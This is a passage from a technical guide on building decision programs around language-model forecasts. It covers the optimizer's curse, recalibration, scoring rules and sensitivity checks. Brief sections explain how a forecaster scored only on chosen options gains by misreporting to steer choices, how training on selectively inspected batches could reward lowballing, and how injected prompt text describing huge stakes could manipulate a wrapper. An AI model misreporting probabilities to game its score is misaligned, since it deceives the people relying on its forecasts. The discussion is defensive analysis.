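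A good Brier score does not ensure this. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half of all events happen, and a forecaster states either 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always stating 0.5. But suppose the events are defects in 100 batches, and the recall's costs apply. Acting on the forecasts leads to 10 needless recalls and 10 missed defects, which cost 100 in total. Acting on the base rate means recalling every batch, which costs 50. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that under any bounded proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, a forecaster can match the base rate's score and still leave some decision makers clearly worse off.

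The forecaster is overconfident. If it stated the actual frequencies, 0.2 and 0.8, instead of 0 and 1, the code would recall every batch and the cost would fall to 50. In general, calibrated forecasts have a low U-calibration error, because any decision maker's total regret is at most four times the total calibration error.

A low U-calibration error is a minimum standard for a wrapper, because it shows that the model's probabilities do no harm but not that the code is getting all it could from them. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who states 0.25 for events that never happen and 0.75 for events that always do. The U-calibration error is zero, since nobody does worse with these forecasts than with the base rate of 0.5. But code that recalls a batch when the stated probability of a defect is above 0.1 would recall all the sound batches along with the defective ones. Hu and Wu's preferred measure,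 the most that any user could gain from recalibration, would be above zero here.

A builder who knows the losses need only compare the total loss from acting on the model's probabilities with the total loss from acting on the base rate. If the losses may change or differ between users, the builder can repeat the comparison at every threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, on a suitable scale, the largest excess loss over the base rate at any threshold is at least half the U-calibration error. Checking thresholds is enough only when there are two states. With more, a forecaster can be well calibrated for each state separately and still leave some decision makers much worse off than the base rate would.

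## How maximizing picks out overestimated options

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that it occurs even when every estimate is right on average. It therefore affects wrappers that compare many options, even if a builder checks their numbers one at a time and finds no bias.

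### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose ten crops would each earn a farmer exactly $100,000, and a program's estimates of those earnings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $10,000. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the program recommends the crop with the highest estimate, which is about $115,400 on average, and the farmer who plants it still earns only $100,000.

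If s is the standard deviation of the errors, the average overstatement for equally good options is:

| Number of options | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 5 | 1.16s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.5s |

The curse does not depend on the options being equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value. Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the one with the highest true value "best". Then

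V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The first step holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. If the estimates are right on average, the last expression averages zero, so the overstatement on the left averages zero or more.

The size of the overstatement depends on how the errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner is overstated by 0.5 on average. The average overstatement is zero if both errors always have the same sign, and 1 if they always have opposite signs, because one estimate is then always too high. For any number of equally good options whose errors all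 have the same correlation ρ, the figures in the table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves them.

If a language model overestimates demand for a new product, the code will overvalue every factory site for making it, which hardly affects the choice of site. In the recall decision, however, a single error in the probability of a defect raises one option's expected utility and lowers the other's. Suppose the true probability is 0.1, so that recalling and not recalling both have an expected utility of −0.9, and the model is equally likely to give 0.05 or 0.15. If it gives 0.05, the code leaves the batch on sale and computes an expected utility of −0.45. If it gives 0.15, the code recalls the batch and computes −0.85. The average is −0.65, which is 0.25 too high even though the model's probability is right on average.

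### False expectations and worse choices

In that example the firm loses nothing by its choice, because the options are equally good. It only expects a better result than it will get. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate this harm from the harm of choosing a worse option. Their identity is

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) = [V(chosen) − μ(best)] + [μ(best) − μ(chosen)]

The left side is how far the chosen option falls short of its estimate, and the last bracket is the regret from choosing the wrong option. Suppose apples would earn $100,000 and avocados $90,000, but the program estimates $95,000 for apples and $110,000 for avocados. The farmer plants avocados and earns $20,000 less than estimated, but only $10,000 less than apples would have earned.

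A broken promise is harmful in itself if the farmer borrowed against the estimate, or paid to switch crops because of it. It can also be large when regret is small. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1:

| Gap between neighboring options | Average overstatement | Chance of choosing the best |
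|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original article gave 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the right figure, and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old numbers.

With two options, regret, by contrast, is zero when they are equally good, because neither choice loses anything. It peaks at about 0.24s when they differ by roughly s, and falls to 0.05s when they differ by 3s, because the code then rarely picks the worse one.

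### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the decision maker would have expected beforehand. If true values are normally distributed around a prior mean m with standard deviation τ, and an estimate V has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule gives

corrected value = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

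The fraction in brackets is the weight on the evidence. Since it is below 1, the formula pulls every estimate toward the prior mean, which is why statisticians call it shrinkage. With a prior mean of 5 and a spread of 3:

| Option | Estimate | Error | Weight | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 9.5 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 9/34 | 6.85 |

The correction changes the code's choice from B to A. B's higher estimate is only weak evidence that B is better, because its estimate is often off by 5, while A's is probably about right.

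If every option has the same prior and the same size of error, the weight is the same for all of them, so shrinkage cannot change their order. With errors of 3 for every option, estimates of 12 and 11 become 8.5 and 8. Shrinkage can still change what the farmer should do if there is also an alternative of known value. If a crop already in the ground reliably earns 9, the program would replace it based on the estimate of 12 but keep it based on the corrected value of 8.5.

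This explains why Berman and colleagues recommend using uncorrected estimates to choose between treatments in an experiment and corrected ones to predict how well the winner will do. They simulated experiments whose treatments had equally variable outcomes. Some of the corrections they tested set aside part of the data or add noise, which makes it harder to identify the best treatment. Their advice suits options whose estimates are equally reliable, but not a choice like the one between A and B.

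Ben-Haim objects that shrinkage requires someone to supply the prior. In the example, option B would win if typical options were worth more than about 9.2 instead of 5, or if the prior's spread were above about 7.7 instead of 3. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) identifies Smith and Winkler's method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the options themselves. If the estimates for many similar options have a variance of 12 and errors account for 9 of it, the true values have a variance of about 3, so each estimate gets a weight of 3/12, or one quarter.

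The size of a language model's errors is also uncertain. A builder who estimates σ only from the spread of repeated answers will shrink the estimates too little, because that spread doesn't reflect any error the answers share.

### When calibrated estimates escape the curse

An estimate can be right on average in two ways. Smith and Winkler start by assuming that, for any given true value, the errors average zero. The decision maker needs each option's true value to equal its estimate on average, for any given set of estimates. If this second property holds for every option given everything the code sees, it also holds for whichever option the code selects, so the selected option's estimate is not too high on average. Corrected values have this property if the prior and the error sizes are right.

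Maximizing can pick out overestimated options even when the probabilities are calibrated. But in the recall decision, where the code computes both expected utilities from one probability, calibration is enough to make the chosen option's computed expected utility right on average. The model that gave 0.05 or 0.15 to batches with a true probability of 0.1 was not calibrated, because 10% of the batches to which it gave 0.05 were defective. Its errors averaged zero only across all the batches.

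Maximizing can pick out overestimated options even when the estimates for each option are calibrated. Suppose a chain is choosing between two sites in the same town. Half the time the local economy grows and a shop at either site would succeed; otherwise both would fail. The program queries the model about each site in a separate call. In each call, the model independently has an 80% chance of judging the economy correctly, and it gives a probability of success of 0.8 if it predicts growth and 0.2 if it doesn't. Its answers about each site are calibrated. But the code picks the site with the higher probability, which averages 0.60, while only half the chosen shops succeed. When the two answers disagree, the true probability is 0.5, but the code reports 0.8.

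The builder can avoid this by asking the model once about the economy and using the answer for both sites, or by averaging the two answers before comparing the sites. More generally, a calibration check has to cover estimates for the options the code chose as well as for all options.

### A 60% gain that did not exist

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) showed how far the predicted benefit of a decision can exceed the real benefit when a predictive model passes the usual checks. They simulated a program that places refugees in 43 locations. A refugee's chance of finding work depended equally on personal characteristics and location, and no location suited one kind of person better than another, so with every place filled, no reassignment could raise the expected employment rate.

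In one simulation, researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated past placements and used them to find the best placements for 1,000 new refugees. The same models predicted that these placements would produce gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee placement had estimated gains of 22–75% in much the same way. The simulation does not show that the published gains were false, and one of the teams behind those studies has since found gains with a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes.

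In the simplest of their examples, the error comes from fitting a straight line to a curve, not from noise. A treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose, then drops sharply just before the maximum. Suppose it reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose and falls to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted to unlimited data from random doses has a typical error of only about 6. But the line keeps rising, so the program picks the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the actual benefit is zero.

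Fitting another straight line to fresh data would give the same wrong answer. Retraining on resampled data also did not reliably remove the false gains in the refugee simulation, where one type of model repeated its errors each time it was retrained. Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of 55 papers in *Management Science* that optimized decisions with an estimated model also used an estimated model to measure the benefit, and 35 of them used the same model for both.

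The models were accurate and calibrated across past cases, in which treatments had been assigned at random. The optimizer then concentrated on the few combinations where the models were too optimistic. If people rarely tried those combinations, calibration on past cases is weak evidence that the models' predictions for them are accurate.

The same mechanism applies to language models, whose errors can also persist however many times the program queries them. A firm's record of forecasts mostly covers options it took, while a wrapper may recommend one that nobody has tried. The 60% figure does not carry over, because the refugee program could exploit errors in 43 predictions for each of 1,000 people, whereas a firm comparing three options has far fewer errors to exploit. A language model may also overestimate all three options by the same amount, which would inflate the chosen option's expected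 utility without changing the choice.

### Keeping the best-measured change

The winner's curse also affects systems that improve themselves by trial and error. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program scored them on a fixed set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They also measured accuracy on 600 separate questions not used in the selection.

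The main experiment used four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each. The final score on the selection questions exceeded the separately measured accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In another experiment, a newer model started from instructions that already worked well. With 16 questions, the reported gains over the first four runs averaged 12.5 points for classifying general questions and 14.1 points for classifying bank customers' requests, but the true changes were −2.2 and 0.0 points.

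Their model of the loop splits each error into a part that all candidates share and a part of their own. Let e be the standard deviation of a candidate's own error, s the spread of the candidates' true values, and κ the multiplier for the number of candidates, such as 1.54 for ten. When the test questions are fresh,

average overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

If the candidates are equally good, this reduces to κ × e, as in Smith and Winkler's example. The shared error does not appear because it averages zero and cannot affect which candidate is chosen. In Hu and Tang's runs, roughly half the error variance was shared.

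A shared error still matters when the program compares the winner with something outside the group, such as the current instructions or a supplier whose performance the firm already knows. The corrected value of a candidate is then

m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − group average) + [s² / (s² + e² + K × c²)] × (group average − m)

where K is the number of candidates and c is the standard deviation of the shared error. Suppose ten options have a prior mean of 5, a spread of 3 and an error of their own of 3. Their estimates average 8, and the highest is 12. If the errors are independent, the corrected value of the top option is 8.5. With a shared error of 3 as well, it is 7.25, because the high average is probably due to that error. A firm with a reliable alternative worth 8 should switch in the first case and stay put in the second.

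Better acceptance rules did not help Hu and Tang's loops. A rule based on this formula finished 2.1 points lower than keeping the best-measured version, though the difference could be due to chance. The rule used priors estimated from earlier runs, and the formula does not account for the loop's reuse of test questions. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions was more useful because it removed the average bias from the reported gains, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

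The results apply directly to a builder who tries many prompts for a wrapper and keeps the one that scores best on a few past cases. They apply less directly to the wrapper's own estimates, because Hu and Tang's errors came from small samples and shrank with more questions, while a language model's error about avocado prices can persist however many times the model is called. The formulas still work if a builder can estimate the shared and separate errors from real outcomes.

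### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

The most extreme overestimates come from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous utility. Suppose a foundation can fund either a clinic that will save 100 lives or a research project that might prevent a disaster that would kill ten billion people. If the language model estimates the project's chance of success at 1 in 10 million, the code calculates an expected value of 1,000 lives and chooses the project. If the estimate is 1 in a billion, the expected value is 10 lives and the code chooses the clinic. No track record can show which estimate is right, because a million similar projects would probably all fail under either estimate.

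The choice therefore depends on a number that the model generated with little basis. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises an astronomical reward. If the promised reward can grow faster than its probability falls, a large enough promise will make an expected-utility maximizer pay. Anyone who can add text to the prompt could try the same thing on a wrapper by describing large enough stakes.

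An ordinary rare risk, such as contamination with a probability of 0.02 and a loss of 100, also determines the recall decision, but a firm can estimate its probability from the records of many producers.

Shrinkage can help when an estimate is extreme. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* considers a case in which Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is asked to fund a project because an analysis gave it an extremely high expected value. With the earlier prior mean of 5 and spread of 3, an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to about 5.01. If the error grows in proportion to the estimate, larger estimates shrink even closer to 5.

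However, under the normal prior in this calculation, a true value of 1,000 is practically impossible. With a prior that allows for a few projects of immense value, the corrected figure could still be very large. One commenter on the essay objects that the method still relies on prior estimates of value and may hide old mistakes. The objection is strong here, because the builder's assumption about extreme values can determine the choice, just as the model's invented probability did.

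Another response is to use bounded utilities, which never exceed some maximum. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, a state with a probability of 1 in a billion can change an option's expected utility by at most one billionth. A bound also prevents infinite expected utilities. Without one, a game that yields a utility of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has infinite expected utility, because each possible outcome adds 1 to the total.

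The main argument against bounds is that they make a decision maker too cautious about large gains. Suppose the utility of saving N lives is N / (N + 1,000), which can never exceed 1. Saving 10,000 lives for certain has a utility of 0.909. A 90% chance of saving a million has an expected utility of 0.899, so the code rejects the gamble, even though the gamble would save 90 times as many lives on average. Moving the bound changes where this happens but does not prevent it.

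Removing the bounds on utility also causes a problem. Suppose someone with a certain prize gets a series of offers, each of which multiplies the prize by 1,000 and cuts the chance of winning it by 1%. Each offer looks attractive, but after accepting 2,000 of them, the person has only about a 2 in a billion chance of winning anything. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse a prize 1,000 times as large because it is 1% less likely, or have circular preferences.

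A builder may bound the utilities without noticing. If the model rates outcomes from 0 to 100, the worst outcome on the list gets 0, and the model may rate a fatal contamination only a little below a product that doesn't work. For most business decisions, the user can reasonably set a bound, for instance at the loss that would bankrupt the firm. The code can also repeat the calculation without the least likely states and, if the choice changes, refer the decision to a person.

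### When the choice determines which forecast gets a score

The errors described so far are unintentional, but a forecaster may also have a reason to misreport if its forecasts determine which option is chosen and the decision maker later scores only the forecast for that option.

Suppose repair A fixes a machine with probability 0.6 and repair B with probability 0.1. The code picks the repair with the higher reported probability, and the forecaster tries to minimize its expected Brier score. Honest reports give an expected score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.24 if the code picks A and 0.09 if it picks B. The forecaster does better by reporting 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B. The code then picks B, and because A is never tried, nobody finds out that the report about it was false. The Brier score rewards honesty about any single event, but here it also rewards steering the code toward B, whose failure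 is easier to predict.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this problem for a decision maker who always takes the option with the best forecast, as a wrapper does. They showed that when several experts revise a shared forecast in a market, no scoring rule gives every expert a reason to be honest under this decision rule. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011), Chen and Kash worked out which scoring rules reward honesty under different decision rules.

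One remedy that Chen and co-authors developed is to choose partly at random. Suppose the firm uses the lower-ranked repair 5% of the time and the higher-ranked one 95% of the time, and divides each score by the probability of using that repair (0.05 or 0.95). Both forecasts then carry the same weight on average, and honest forecasting is again the best strategy. However, the firm sometimes deliberately picks the worse repair, which in this case means an average of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 fewer successful repairs per decision. That loss may be acceptable when repairing machines but not when deciding whether to recall contaminated food.

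In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied a firm that always follows an expert's recommendation. They proved that the expert's reward must then amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the firm's utility. An expert who owns a share wants the best option chosen. If the firm offers shares at gradually rising prices, the expert buys until the price reaches what a share is worth, and that price reveals the expected utility of the recommended option.

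For a report r and an actual utility u, both zero or above, one such rule is

reward = r × u − r² / 2

If the true expected utility is μ, the expert maximizes the expected reward by reporting r = μ, which gives μ² / 2. With a utility of 1 for a working machine and 0 otherwise, an honest expert expects a reward of 0.18 for recommending repair A and only 0.005 for repair B, so recommending A is now better. The reward equals minus half the Brier score, plus half a point whenever the machine works. That half point cancels the advantage that the Brier score alone gives to recommending a repair that will predictably fail.

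Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that such rules cannot reward accuracy about anything except the expected utility of the recommended option. If the firm also rewards the expert for predicting the exact outcome, the expert again favors options that are easy to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes an exception. If the firm knows that any two options differ in expected utility by at least some amount, it can add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make the expert recommend a worse option.

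*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two forecasters compete instead. Both predict the result of every option, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. Neither gains by steering the firm toward an option whose result is easy to predict, because it is equally easy for both. The proof that honesty is strictly best requires the firm to choose an option on which the forecasts differ whenever there is one, so a small disagreement could lead it to choose a bad option.

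There seems to be no published experiment in which a language model misreported for this reason. The results above are theorems about forecasters who try to maximize their scores. In Yamin and colleagues' medical experiments, merely mentioning a scoring rule in the prompt had little effect on strong models' probabilities, so a wrapper around a fixed model probably doesn't cause such misreporting.

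Training the model on the results of the code's own decisions could bias its probabilities. Suppose a firm inspects only the batches it recalls, and fine-tunes the model to lower its Brier score on those batches. For a batch with a 0.3 chance of being defective, an honest report leads to a recall and an expected penalty of 0.21. A report of 0.09 keeps the batch on sale, so nobody inspects it and there is no penalty. Training could therefore favor low reports for uncertain batches, even if the model never plans to deceive anyone. The firm can avoid this by training on cases whose outcomes it learns regardless of what the code decides, such as a random sample of batches that it inspects before the code decides.

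## Testing and correcting a wrapper before relying on it

A builder can find many of a wrapper's faults by running it on past decisions whose outcomes the firm knows. The quick checks come first because recalibration cannot fix a program that fails them.

| Check | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Replace the forecasts with equal probabilities | Whether the forecasts improve the choices |
| Shuffle the utilities | Whether something other than the utilities drives the choice |
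| Compare with the model's direct decision | Whether the code adds anything |
| Reorder and reword the prompts | How much of each answer comes from the prompt |
| Score the choices on many independent occasions | Whether an apparent gain could be luck |
| Fit a recalibration function to past outcomes | Whether the probabilities are consistently too high or too low |
| Calculate the break-even points | Whether the remaining errors could reverse the choice |

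### Removing one part at a time

When equal probabilities replaced GPT-4's forecasts, *DeLLMa* got only two fewer of its 120 farming problems right. The forecasts help more on the made-up record of 100 batches. With a probability of 0.5 for every batch, the code would recall them all, at a cost of 87 instead of the 57 it incurs with the forecasts.

The fair way to value the forecasts is to compare them with the best single action applied to every batch. Comparing them with the same forecasts shuffled among the batches exaggerates their value. With shuffled forecasts, the code recalls 40 batches at random, which on average means about 35 needless recalls and 8 missed defects, for a cost of 105. The real forecasts then seem to save 48, but a firm without forecasts could get part of that saving by recalling every batch.

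To test whether the choice depends on the utilities, the program shuffles them among all the state-option pairs. No option then has an advantage, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, which is 30.4% on the farming problems. If it stays well above that, the choice depends on something other than the utilities. For example, the code may break ties in favor of the first option, and the best option may often come first. The shuffle has to mix utilities from different options. *DeLLMa* gives each of a fruit's 64 scores equal weight, so shuffling them within the fruit leaves its average, and the choice, unchanged.

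The optimization residual can be estimated from past cases as the average actual loss of the model's direct decisions minus the average actual loss of the wrapper's choices. Only cases where the two disagree contribute to this difference. The prompt for the direct decision should require an answer, because the model may otherwise decline the hard cases. Yamin and colleagues asked the model both whether it could decide and what it would choose if it had to.

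### Reordering and rewording the prompts

The order of the questions can matter more than their wording. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two older models, for a prior probability, a posterior probability (after seeing the evidence) and the likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis. Asking for the likelihoods first instead of last substantially changed the estimates. By contrast, GPT-4o's median posterior in a scenario about a doctor was 99% with either of two wordings. A builder should therefore vary the order of the questions as well as their wording, or ask each question in a separate call.

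Tests can also vary the order of the evidence. Sun and colleagues showed the models each table of past cases in five random orders.

A difference between two prompts may be only noise, so the program also has to repeat identical prompts. *Hearsay or Fact?* did this for a subset of 20 items, asking every version of each question a second time. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation σ and the program averages n answers to each of two prompts, then

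standard error of the difference = σ × √(2/n)

If repeated answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, the standard error of the difference between two wordings' mean answers is 0.063 with five answers per prompt, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be sampling noise. With 20 answers per prompt, the standard error is 0.032.

Some changes of wording should change the answer. The same study presents evidence either as something the reader has learned or as something that someone said. "Someone said that the supplier changed its process" should normally move the probability of a defect less than the plain statement that it did. If a model's answers stay the same despite such differences, they are stable because the model fails to account for relevant information.

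When harmless changes shift the answers, the builder can average over several wordings or keep the one with the best Brier score on past cases. Choosing the wording after seeing which option it favors would defeat the purpose of the check.

### Counting independent occasions

*DeLLMa*'s 120 farming problems all depend on one year's ranking of seven fruits, so they provide far less evidence than 120 separate decisions. If n decisions fall into groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

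n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent decisions. With twelve problems from each of ten years and a correlation of 0.5, 120 problems are worth about 18. Adding more years helps much more than adding more combinations of fruit from the same year.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) faced the same difficulty in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers. Their main experiment had 448 results but only eight graders and eight subjects. They calculated margins of error by resampling whole graders and whole subjects. A firm can do the same with years or suppliers.

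The test needs many decisions, even if they are independent. Suppose the wrapper and the direct decision disagree on 10% of batches, the wrapper always recalls those batches, and 20% of them are defective. Across all batches, the wrapper then saves 9 with probability 0.02 and loses 1 with probability 0.08. Its average advantage is 0.10 per batch, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The firm needs (2 × 1.3 / 0.10)², or about 680 batches, for that advantage to be twice its standard error. With fewer cases, it can still find large errors, but it can't show that one method is slightly better.

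### Recalibrating from past outcomes

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with an estimate of how often the event happens when the model gives that number. Platt scaling does this with a smooth S-shaped curve. For a stated probability s, a common version is

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × logit(s) + b)))

where logit(s) is the log-odds and the code picks a and b to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Setting b to zero gives temperature scaling, which has only one number to fit. It can correct overconfidence or underconfidence but leaves 0.5 where it is.

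In the record of 100 batches, 5% of those given a probability of 0.05 were defective, as were 25% of those given 0.15. The best fit is a = 1.53 and b = 1.55, which corrects a stated 0.10 to 0.14 and a stated 0.079 to the threshold of 0.1. With two options and a rising curve, recalibrating is the same as moving the cutoff, here from 0.1 to 0.079. The evidence for moving it is weak, because if the true defect rate in the second group were 15%, we would expect six of its 40 batches to be defective, and the observed ten is less than two standard deviations above that.

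Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It finds the function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error. Suppose a record has four groups of 50 batches:

| Stated probability | Observed frequency | Isotonic correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The middle frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method merges the two groups and assigns their average to both. It can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the cases, but it fits chance variation more closely than Platt scaling does.

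*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared the two methods on ordinary statistical classifiers and examined how much data each needs. Citing this paper, the *Probability calibration* page in the documentation for scikit-learn, a Python library, says that isotonic regression does as well as the S-shaped curve or better with more than about 1,000 cases. It recommends the S-shaped curve for small samples.

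Recent results suggest that the simpler methods need much less data. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates whether a language model's answers are correct. With about 100 labeled examples, Platt scaling cut its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.080. The choice between the two methods hardly matters with thousands of cases. On 4,974 forecasting questions, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) got Brier scores of 0.0756 with isotonic regression and 0.0757 with Platt scaling. Both corrected forecasts that came from outside the language model.

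When an event is rare, the number of times it occurs matters more than the number of cases. At a 2% defect rate, 100 batches contain only about two defects.

A single correction can also make calibration worse when a model is overconfident on some types of question and underconfident on others. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested a small model that sorts text into categories. Its calibration error over all 1,065 items was only 0.073, but the model was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. Using one temperature for all questions raised the error to 0.173. Using a separate temperature for each type of question cut the average error across types from 0.143 to 0.073, and ten labeled items per type were enough for most of the gain. Platt scaling needed about 20 items per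 type to reach a similarly low error, and isotonic regression needed about 80.

A builder with small groups can blend a correction curve fitted to all cases with one fitted to each group. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* does this once it has 150 outcomes, and makes no correction before then. It gives the group's curve a weight of n / (n + 50), where n is the number of outcomes in the group, so the two curves count equally when a group has 50 outcomes. It fits the curves only to earlier questions and tests them on later ones, as a wrapper's builder should.

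### When the cases change

A correction fitted to one kind of case can make results worse on another. In Khan and Misri's experiment, separate temperatures helped 31 of 33 versions of the model when the test items came from the same pool as the fitting items, but only 21 when the test items came from an entirely new set. A correction fitted to clean text also recovered only 63% of the possible benefit on the most heavily altered text.

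Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections on one subject, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summaries. They report a harm rate of 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted to the old subject and 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted to 16 labeled cases from the new one. A change in the share of graded answers that were correct did not reliably signal a bad transfer, since the same change could also accompany a good one.

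It has been proved that no method can guarantee calibration on new cases without labels from those cases or assumptions about them. Suppose a new supplier's defect rate could be 5% or 55%, and the paperwork would look the same either way. Any single estimate of the defect probability would be off by at least 25 percentage points for one of those rates. A firm with a new supplier should therefore inspect a few of the supplier's batches before trusting a correction fitted to earlier suppliers.

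Using a correction from other research is riskier still. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied Platt scaling with a fixed coefficient of √3, taken from earlier work, on the theory that language models give probabilities too close to 0.5. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. In the recall case, this correction would lower the probability from 0.15 to 0.047, and the code would leave the batch on sale.

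### When outcomes exist only for some choices

If the firm opens only the batches it recalls, it doesn't know the defect rate among the rest. Suppose it recalls 40 of 100 batches, finds 10 defective and never learns how many of the other 60 are defective. The overall defect rate could be anything from 10% to 70%.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of this problem in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Medical researchers had long known it as verification bias, which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a lender or judge refits a model using only accepted cases. In the paper's example, every accepted case turns out well, so refitting pushes the model's estimate to its upper limit, regardless of how the rejected cases would have turned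 out.

Statisticians can correct for the missing outcomes under two assumptions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states for decisions like these. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded information, the chance of seeing the outcome doesn't depend on the outcome. This fails if a manager recalls batches because of a worrying phone call that nobody wrote down. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of being in the record. A wrapper breaks overlap because it makes the same choice every time the probability falls below the threshold.

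The firm can restore overlap by opening a random fifth of the batches it would otherwise sell unopened and counting each of them five times when it fits the correction. If it can afford only a few inspections, it should use them where each further outcome would remove the most uncertainty for its cost. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of extreme losses compatible with incomplete records and ranks groups of cases on this basis.

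### How far an input has to move

After these corrections, the builder can ask how wrong an input would have to be to change a particular decision. Suppose the firm has a third option, which is to leave the batch on sale but warn customers. The utilities are:

| Option | Batch is defective | Batch is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | −9 | 0 |
| Warn | −3 | −0.25 |
| Recall | 0 | −1 |

If p is the probability of a defect, the expected utilities are −9p for selling, −0.25 − 2.75p for warning and −1 + p for recalling. Selling is best when p is below 0.04, warning is best between 0.04 and 0.20, and recalling is best above 0.20.

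Suppose ten answers from the model are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.15, 0.18, 0.19, 0.23 and 0.25. Their average is 0.15, which gives −1.35 for selling, −0.66 for warning and −0.85 for recalling, so the code warns customers. To reverse that choice, one of these inputs would have to change as follows, with the others held fixed:

| Input | Current value | Break-even value | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
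| Probability of a defect | 0.15 | 0.20 | Recall |
| Probability of a defect | 0.15 | 0.04 | Sell |
| Loss from a defect after a warning | 3 | 4.25 | Recall |
| Cost of warning about a sound batch | 0.25 | 0.47 | Recall |
| Cost of a needless recall | 1 | 0.78 | Recall |
| Loss from a defect after selling | 9 | 4.42 | Sell |

The required change in a utility is the gap between the two options' expected utilities divided by the probability of the state. The gap between warning and recalling is 0.1875, so the loss from a defect after a warning has to rise by 0.1875 / 0.15 = 1.25.

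The answers have a standard deviation of 0.064, so their average has a standard error of 0.020. The average is about 2.5 standard errors from the nearest break-even probability, 0.20, so random noise is fairly unlikely to have put it on the wrong side. But two of the ten answers, if used alone, would have led the program to recall the batch.

Testing one input at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. If p is 0.18 and the loss after a warning is 3.6, recalling has an expected loss of 0.82, compared with 0.85 for warning, but neither change alone would make recalling the better choice.

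The spread of repeated answers measures only noise. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 often made the same decision in every run, even when they increased the randomness of its answers, yet its direct decisions were no better than guessing. A builder should therefore use a wider range that also reflects differences between wordings and the model's errors on past cases. If that range is 0.08 to 0.30, it includes the break-even point of 0.20, so the choice is fragile.

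### Buying information or calling a person

More information is worth getting if its expected value exceeds its cost. At p = 0.15, the best option has an expected loss of 0.6625. An inspection that always finds a defect would reduce this loss to zero, because the firm could recall defective batches and sell sound ones. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.6625, and an inspection that costs 0.3 is worthwhile. Inspecting would be the best choice for any p from 0.08 to 0.30, so the firm doesn't need a more precise estimate within that range.

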